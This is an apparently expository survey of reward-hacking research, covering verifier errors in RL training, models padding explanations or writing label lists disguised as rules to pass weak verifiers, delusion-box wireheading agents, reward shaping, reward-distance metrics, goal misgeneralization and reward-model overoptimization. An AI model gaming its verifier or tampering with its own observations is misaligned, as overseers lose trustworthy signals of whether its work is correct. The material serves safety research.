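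The proof assumes that errors depend on where the robot receives the information. A short circuit in the shower fits this assumption, but a supervisor who wrongly believes that robots should spend all day in the shower will repeat the mistake in every room. Taking a majority doesn't help when all the reports share an error, as with the judge that misreads an instruction.

### What the training record leaves out

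*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that train on automated checks. If the verifier accepts an answer with probability p, a share q of accepted answers are wrong, and the verifier never rejects a correct answer, then an answer is correct with probability p(1 − q).

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers, p | 50% | 70% |
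| Wrong share of accepted answers, q | 10% | 50% |
| Correct answers, p(1 − q) | 45% | 35% |
| Accepted errors, pq | 5% | 35% |

The average reward is p, so in this invented example a developer would see it rise from 0.5 to 0.7 while the model gets worse. For small changes, written dp and dq, the change in correct answers is

$$(1-q)\,dp - p\,dq$$

As more answers are accepted, the share of errors among them grows. Correct answers become rarer whenever the loss from this growing share exceeds the gain from accepting more answers.

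Whether this happens depends partly on where training starts. In the simplest case, a model chooses between a correct answer, a wrong answer the verifier accepts, and an answer the verifier rejects. Training makes the two accepted answers more common in total, but it favours whichever is already more common. If the accepted wrong answer starts out more common than the correct one, its lead grows, and the correct answer can become rarer. In one of the paper's simulations, the share of correct answers rose when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell throughout when q started at 50%.

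Moya and colleagues prove that no method can reliably detect whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers from the training record alone, meaning all the prompts, answers, verdicts and updates to the model. Suppose the verifier accepts 700 of 1,000 answers. All 700 might be right, or half of them might be wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts either way, so the training program makes the same updates and produces the same record. A monitor that uses only this record is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases.

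For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce the wrong answers while preserving the right ones. The record would look the same if the right and wrong answers were swapped, and the same correction would then reduce the right answers and preserve the wrong ones.

This proof applies only to methods that know nothing about the task beyond the verifier's verdicts. A programmer who reads the accepted answers may easily spot mistakes by using knowledge that the verdicts don't contain.

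An audit provides this knowledge by determining whether an accepted answer is correct. In the example above, a random audit of 100 accepted answers would find about 10 errors early in training and about 50 later, with standard errors of 3 and 5, so the change would be easy to detect. Rare errors are harder to catch. If a fault affects 1% of accepted answers, an audit of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it.

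Moya and colleagues also use audits to change the training. Their method calculates which adjustment to the model would make the audited errors less likely, then removes the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate. The share of accepted answers then grows as before, so any probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

One test used a model with half a billion parameters that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer and applying the correction raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

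This is a very favourable case for audits, because a program can check all the digits instantly and without mistakes. For most real tasks, an audit takes expert time, and experts make mistakes. Still, the small loss from auditing only a quarter of the answers suggests that a check that takes expert time can be valuable even if a developer can't apply it to every answer.

### Which errors do harm

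Verifiers that make mistakes don't always ruin training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares different verifier mistakes on a task where the true reward can be calculated exactly. In the task, rules allow or block an AI agent's requests based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and previous violations. A language model has to name the features that caused each decision. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features matter in each case.

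The researchers trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model, each with a different flawed verifier, and used the exact score only to track the results. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The starting model had a true score of 0.731 out of 1. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

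| Verifier | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.50 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the named features settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
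| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.31 | 0.641 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a version of the rules with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model as judge | 0.09 | 0.865 |

The verifier that checked whether the named features settled the decision had a loophole, because a list of all ten features always settles it. The model learned to pad its answers, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. Its final score on the flawed measure was 0.940, while its true score fell. The model also learned to pad its answers when trained with the verifier that looked only for missing features.

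When the verifier checked only the decision, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. It nearly always stated the decision correctly, so all its attempts got the same reward. The verifiers with a missing rule or confused features did little harm. They often gave the wrong score but usually ranked the explanations correctly, and the training method depends mainly on the ranking.

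Random misreading did more damage than its rate suggests, because a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations. But verifiers that overrated explanations did roughly 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them, after allowing for selection error and for steps that taught nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend a strict verifier over a lenient one when a designer has to choose. They explain that a lenient verifier rewards the model for a bad habit, whereas a strict one mostly wastes good examples.

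The researchers repeated the main test of padding in ten runs with different software. The flawed verifier did some harm in all ten, clearly in seven, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. They couldn't explain the difference. Generous verifiers again did more damage, but the ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 1 to 10.5.

A real test suite gave a much more reassuring result. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. Some copies were rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the others for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Before training, Zhang set the threshold for a harmful difference at 1.5 percentage points.

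After 400 steps, the copies trained on the larger set were 0.20 points better on new tasks, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. Two other small models also stayed within the threshold. The original tests mainly made training look better than it was, adding 8.37 points to the average reward.

About 15% of the programs rewarded for passing these tests failed the larger set. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failures and concluded that about 48% of the programs were wrong, while most of the others had failed because of faulty tests or time limits. Roughly 7% of the rewarded programs were therefore wrong.

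In Moya and colleagues' terms, p rose but q stayed about the same, so correct answers became more common. Zhang found that the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and that training did not increase their share of the accepted programs. When a group contained both a correct program and an accepted error, they received the same advantage, so the update did not favour the error.

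The two experiments probably had different results because padding is a single habit that raises the reward on every case, so rewarding it on one case reinforces it on all of them. The wrong Python programs were unrelated mistakes; on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that an error matters most when a policy can learn to trigger it. But the experiments also used different tasks, models and rewards, and Zhang warns against extending the result to larger models or longer training.

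Both studies found useful warning signs that can be detected before training. Selection error, together with whether a verifier was too generous, largely predicted what kind of problem the verifier would cause. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. In the tasks where this revealed errors, 46% of the programs rewarded during training failed the larger set, compared with 2% in the other tasks. Both methods need a better check to compare the verifier with.

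### Agents that can reach their own sensors

In these experiments, the model could exploit a verifier's errors but could not create new ones. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) considers an agent with complete control over what it observes. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world, and the agent can program it to replace any incoming observation with another.

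An agent that maximises its reward programs the box to show the highest reward at every step. An agent whose goal depends on what it observes, such as seeing a clean room, makes the box display a clean room. An agent that aims to predict its observations also uses the box, because it can easily predict a sequence it wrote itself. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau analyse, only the one that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing from observations it invented.

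The reward-maximising agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it believes this with probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄ per step from honest work if the box does exist. Trying the box is worth at least P, because a working box gives a reward of 1. Ignoring it is worth at most

$$P\,\bar r + (1 - P)$$

even if honest work would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P is above 1/(2 − r̄). With an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is about 67%, and with 0.9 it is about 91%. Paying the agent better for honest work can delay the use of the box but cannot prevent it.

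A knowledge-seeking agent wouldn't solve this problem for a designer who wants a clean house, because it would have no particular interest in cleaning. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* instead favours an agent that scores the state of the world according to its internal model. Such an agent could predict that the delusion box would show a clean room while the real one stayed dirty, so it would gain nothing by using the box. The paper acknowledges that this approach requires an accurate model, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

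Tampering doesn't require a plan or a desire for reward. When Dash and colleagues' model began to judge itself leniently, it had in effect gained control of its reward through ordinary training updates. Ring and Orseau's agents, by contrast, maximise their scores by definition, and Turner would object that training rarely produces agents like that.

Everitt and colleagues treat a hijacked reward channel as another situation in which the observed reward is high and the true reward is low. The agent can learn this if it gets reliable information about the hijacking from another source, such as a supervisor's evaluation made while the channel still works. But a capable agent might interfere with that information too. In their example, an agent that learns values from stories finds a place where every story it receives is about its own greatness. It can still correct the error if it has heard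 enough honest stories elsewhere, but not if it controls all its sources.

Removing a coding agent's write access to the test files protects one source of information about whether the program works. An auditor who runs the finished program on a separate machine provides another, as long as the agent cannot reach that machine or influence the auditor's report.

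## Does a reward keep its meaning when circumstances change?

An independent audit can show that a reward was accurate on the cases the auditor examined, but later cases may differ in three ways. The agent may meet new situations, as when a coding agent trained on well-tested projects starts work on one with hardly any tests. The environment may change so that the same action has different consequences, as when a new version of a library deletes files that the old one archived. The agent's outputs also change as it learns, even if nothing else does.

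Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that this last change undermines the obvious way to check a learned reward, measuring its accuracy on a set of test cases. Optimising the reward moves the agent away from the behaviour that the test cases came from, so a reward model may have to score outputs quite unlike those it learned from. An agent can act cautiously in unfamiliar situations, as in inverse reward design. But a designer would also like to know in advance under which changes a reward will keep its meaning, and there are theorems for a few kinds of change.

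### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers often add bonuses to speed up learning, but a badly chosen bonus can replace the original objective. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

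Suppose the bonus is one point for each metre closer to the goal, and the circle has a radius of 30 metres. In each lap the bicycle gets 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away. A lap therefore earns 60 points, and the agent can ride any number of laps.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping avoids this problem. This method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ rates how promising each state is. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

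$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every state between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs. Without discounting (γ = 1), a loop that ends where it began earns exactly nothing. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the cyclist gains 60 points on one half of the lap and loses 60 on the other.

With discounting, the added rewards around a single loop may not cancel exactly. But as the ride continues, γ^TΦ(s_T) approaches zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. If an attempt can end early in different places, γ^TΦ(s_T) could favour one ending over another. The designer can prevent this by setting Φ to zero at every ending.

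Shaping therefore preserves the best policies regardless of how the environment works or where the agent starts. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, ignore discounting and suppose that two routes between the same places collect bonuses of 5 and 3. In a task where the second route is better by one point, the bonuses make the first route score higher. Only bonuses derived from a potential give every such pair of routes the same total bonus.

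Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* offers another way to understand the result. Many learning algorithms estimate the return that each action will lead to. Wiewiora proves that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates to its estimates as an agent that has no shaping rewards but starts with estimates based on Φ. The potential is in effect an initial guess that the agent can correct through experience.

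The guarantee depends on the designer and the agent using the same discount. Suppose the designer calculates the bonuses with γ = 0.99 but the agent discounts at 0.95. The terms no longer cancel, and each visit to a state adds an extra (0.99 − 0.95)Φ(s). If Φ is 100, that is four points per visit, which may be enough to keep the agent there. Skalse and Abate prove a related result about rewards inferred from behaviour. If the observed person and the agent discount the future differently, the inferred reward can be as wrong as possible for the agent, however small the difference.

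### Comparing two rewards without training an agent

The shaping theorem identifies rewards that are exactly equivalent, but a learned reward is at best close to the intended one. The usual way to find out how close is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can mislead. In its example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

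Their method, called EPIC, compares the two rewards directly. It first removes any shaping from each:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, over randomly chosen actions and next states, and m̄ is the average of m over all states. If a designer raises Φ(s), the reward for each move out of s falls, but so does m(s), which the formula subtracts. The same happens in reverse for s′, and the last term removes the remaining constant.

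EPIC then takes a large sample of moves and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward makes no difference.

Gleave and colleagues prove that as this distance approaches zero, so does the loss from optimising one reward instead of the other. This holds even if the environment works differently from the one used for the comparison, as long as the sample covers every move that the best policy for each reward would make. But the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and ideal coverage, a distance of 0.01 still allows a loss of 16 times the typical size of a reward.

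In experiments, the distance was more informative than the bound suggests. The researchers used several methods to learn rewards for a task in which an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. They then trained new agents on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. In the table, a return closer to zero is better.

| Reward | Distance from true reward, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture of both | True return, original maze | True return, altered maze |
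|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The researchers designed the Mirage reward to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent moving at random seldom gets that far, and an expert has no reason to go there, so samples from either one alone don't reveal the problem. Samples from a mixture of the two do, because the agent gets around the wall and then wanders. Gleave and colleagues note that every black-box test of a reward has this weakness, since it evaluates the reward only on the moves it includes.

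The reward learned from demonstrations failed because the agent's own behaviour changed. The policy trained alongside the reward did well, with a return of −5.4 in the original maze, but a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward got −27.3 there. The reward was apparently adequate for the moves the first policy made, but not for those a new learner tried.

### Agreement that depends on the environment

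Two rewards can favour the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. On a dry floor, where every move succeeds, both favour walking along the middle row. On a slippery floor, the best policy under Cliff walks along the top row instead, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid risking a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff. Somebody who trained agents only on the dry floor could conclude that the rewards were equivalent, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

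Skalse and colleagues object that Gleave and colleagues' bound covers only the best policies, and that it compares the loss with the size of the rewards instead of with the range of returns an agent could get. They also show that EPIC can report a difference where none exists, giving a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. Their own measures, called STARC metrics, take into account how the environment works. They remove shaping, replace the rewards for an action's possible results with their average, and rescale the rewards before measuring the distance d. If the second reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, the loss under the first reward from switching to π₂ satisfies

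$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

where U is a constant for the environment. This covers every pair of policies, so it still applies if training stops early. There is also a matching lower bound, which means that a large distance guarantees that some switch would be costly.

These bounds make the theorem on hackable rewards less alarming, because when two hackable rewards are close in STARC distance, even the worst switch loses only a small part of the available return.

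In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The estimates were less precise on a simulated robot arm, where the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90 instead of zero. They still ranked the rewards correctly, with the exact opposite of the reward furthest away at 1.71.

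Two rewards that are close in one environment may not be close in another. Suppose an agent can either take 6 points or open a box containing a red or a blue ball. Suppose also that two rewards for opening the box agree perfectly when the colours are equally likely.

| Reward | Red ball | Blue ball | Average when 50% are red | Average when 50.1% are red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
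| Second | 1,005 | −995 | 5 | 7 |

With equal chances, both rewards favour taking the 6 points. If the chances shift by a tenth of a percentage point, the second favours opening the box. With more extreme numbers, an even smaller shift would be enough. Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem for rewards inferred from behaviour, because the usual methods cannot distinguish two rewards like these. The inferred reward may be maximally wrong in a new environment, however small the difference from the original.

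This is a worst case, and it requires rewards that vary wildly with the result of an action. The example no longer works if rewards depend only on the situation and the action, so that opening the box earns 5 whatever is inside. But that restriction helps only if the intended reward has this form, and people often care about results. If the designer can sample from the new environment, it is simpler to calculate the STARC distance there.

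Both comparisons require the intended reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained in different ways and putting more trust in the largest group that agrees. That seems reasonable if the models' errors are independent, but models trained on the same people's judgements may well make the same mistakes.

### When the training levels cannot tell two goals apart

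Sometimes the reward remains correct in a new environment but the agent pursues something else. In the CoinRun experiment from the opening section, the reward was correct, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so an agent could earn the same reward by pursuing the coin or by heading for the right-hand end.

Such a failure can look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels when the coin could be elsewhere. A baseline that ran and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in its path.

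Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice was clearly wrong. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

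More varied training often helps. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues needed more variation in a maze, where their agent had been trained to find cheese in the top right corner. It kept relying on the location until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

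Rare exceptions may not be enough, because training usually maximises the average return. If the coin is elsewhere in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of its average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead tries to minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. Running right can lose the entire reward on the rare levels, so those levels matter a great deal under this objective.

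The paper proves that this kind of failure can occur when a policy nearly maximises the average, but not when it nearly minimises the worst regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust to the failure than training on randomised levels, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory describes. No objective can help if the coin is at the end of every available level, because running to the right has no regret in any of them.

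### Renaming the trains

A verifier that checks only the examples in the task can leave the same kind of ambiguity. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for the rule behind the labels. In their simplest illustration, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that trains with a red car go east.

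A verifier that checks only whether an answer labels these two trains correctly will also accept an answer that just lists their labels. Helff and colleagues therefore rename the objects and check each answer again. Train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red.

| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Accepted | Accepted |
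| Train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound | Accepted | Rejected |
| A train is eastbound if it includes car0 | Accepted | Rejected |

The last answer is a list written as a rule. GPT-5 produced a longer version, naming one car after another. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal their shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the model wrote its list as a rule because the task asked for one.

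They tested a range of models on 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty and counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed only with the original names. The models gave 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the tasks and 458 in the harder half. About three-quarters of the shortcuts came from one small model, GPT-5 nano. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, it gave 184 shortcuts and found a real rule about eight times, so if the verifier hadn't renamed anything, about 96% of the answers it accepted from this model would have been shortcuts.

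Shortcuts also increased when GPT-5 mini spent more effort on reasoning. The last column follows from the success rates that Helff and colleagues report.

| Reasoning effort | Shortcuts | Tasks solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | about 550 |
| Medium | 32 | about 680 |
| High | 84 | about 795 |

Most of the extra effort was therefore useful. But the shortcuts were concentrated in tasks where real rules were hard to find. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, they made up about a third of the high-effort answers that passed the weaker check.

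None of the models that had apparently not trained on verifiable rewards took shortcuts. Neither did two versions of the open model OLMo-3 that had trained on them. OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13 shortcuts. These comparisons are suggestive, but the models differ in other ways, and the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier between them. The copy rewarded for labelling the original trains correctly began to take shortcuts around step 250. By the end, its average reward on a 10-point scale was about 3.5 points higher than the stricter check would have given. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with renaming.

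These results all concern one kind of puzzle, and the training comparison used one fairly small model. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the same shortcuts appear in mathematics or other kinds of reasoning. The puzzle is also unusually convenient because a program can rename every object without changing the correct rule.

### Deciding what should not affect the score

Moving the coin and renaming the trains are useful tests because somebody first decided that the coin's position and the trains' names shouldn't matter. A designer can apply the same idea to other rewards by listing changes that should leave the score of a good answer the same, then making those changes and looking for scores that fall. In symbols, if V(x, y) is the score of answer y on task x, and φ is a change to the task that shouldn't matter, a good answer should satisfy

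$$V(\varphi(x), y) = V(x, y)$$

Each test detects only reliance on the thing it changes. For example, a model could list the exact combination of colours and loads for every eastbound train instead of giving a general rule. That answer would still work after renaming, but it would probably fail on new trains.

It is equally important to list changes that should lower the score. Arunkumar and colleagues did something similar when they measured their flawed verifiers before training, by constructing explanations in which they controlled exactly which features each one named. For the coding agent, a short list might look like this:

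| Change | Score should | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the test inputs with others that require the same behaviour | Stay the same | The code may return memorised outputs |
| Rename a variable used only inside the program | Stay the same | The verifier may be checking wording |
| Delete the feature that contained the bug | Fall | The tests don't cover that feature |
| Put the bug back | Fall | The tests don't detect the bug |

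Writing such a list takes judgement, because similar changes can have very different effects. Renaming an internal variable is harmless, but renaming a function that other people's programs call breaks those programs. For the agent choosing between the red line and the yellow gem, no test can identify the right answer until the designer decides whether colour or shape matters.

A designer can list many changes to tasks and environments in advance, but it is much harder to predict what an agent will learn to produce, so it makes sense to repeat the tests on the agent's latest answers during training. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, the two checks gave similar rewards for the first 250 steps, so a designer who compared them only on the model's early answers would have seen no problem. However, a single hand-written list of labels would have exposed the weaker check before training began.

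## How a reward fails as optimisation against it grows

Helff and colleagues' weaker verifier became a worse guide as the model trained against it, although nobody had changed the verifier. This is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

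The slogan leaves out why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which are easy to illustrate with a basketball team that recruits by height:

- Regressional: height is only loosely related to skill, so the tallest applicant is seldom the best player.
- Extremal: the usual relationship breaks down at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
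- Causal: the team's own intervention breaks the relationship. High-heeled shoes make players taller without making them play better.
- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the measure, as when applicants lie about their height.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to handle, because a designer can estimate how much of a high score is due to luck and discount that part. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply once optimisation goes beyond the familiar range.

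### Measuring optimisation pressure

The simplest way to optimise against a reward is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which has an exact formula for best-of-n sampling.

Imagine ranking every answer the policy might give by its proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n answers lands near position u with a probability that is nuⁿ⁻¹ times as high as for a single answer. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

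$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. Choosing the best of 4 answers gives 0.64 nats, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives only 10.

KL divergence is a good measure of optimisation pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence but not the score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues measured pressure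 by the proxy score instead.

### True quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, because measuring how true quality changes as optimisation increases would take a huge number of human judgements. They used this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Since the gold score counts as true quality by definition, they could see when optimising against the proxy stopped improving true quality.

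The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. Two short formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the improvement over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how strong the later decline is. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

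Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The improvement is then d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or between 147 and 148 samples.

| Samples, n | KL divergence (nats) | Distance, d | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
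| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With best-of-n sampling, overshooting the peak does limited damage. Sixteen samples give 90% of the possible benefit, and using 400 times as many samples as the peak requires still preserves two-thirds of it. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because each update starts where the last one ended. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

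Larger reward models held up better. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of proxy, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. Small changes in β matter a lot here, because the second formula peaks at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 20 and raises the best attainable quality by about a third.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for both.

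These curves show only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. The experiment leaves out the mistakes people make when they label answers, such as preferring an answer that only appears to do what they wanted.

### Newer models and the value of more data

Later work has found the same basic shape with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in methods that adjust the policy directly on human preferences, without training a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results, but a simple quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well.

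Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and test it on more recent models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

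In their mathematical model, no policy can improve on the starting one by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities in the brackets is smaller sets the limit. Pressure beyond about log(pM) is therefore wasted at best, and a developer should allow roughly that much.

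More data raises this limit only slowly. If M is 100,000 and p is 1%, log(pM) is about 6.9 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would add 2.3 nats and raise the attainable improvement by about 15%. Nobody knows p for a real system, so the rule is more useful for deciding how much to extend a budget when new data arrives than for setting the initial budget.

The measured peaks closely fitted the predicted square root of log M, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. But a plain logarithm did almost as well for that proxy, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence for the square root is stronger for the two larger proxies. The researchers increased the amount of data by adding prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, so some of the benefit may have come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences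 or full reinforcement learning.

Their theory explains why true quality stops improving, but not why it then declines. It assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers average true quality. The decline must therefore come from a flaw in the proxy itself.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise alone is not enough to make true quality fall as the proxy score rises. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and the same spread. On average, half of any high score is then noise, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. A higher score still predicts a better answer. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of error, called regressional, can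 slow the gain in true quality but cannot reverse it.

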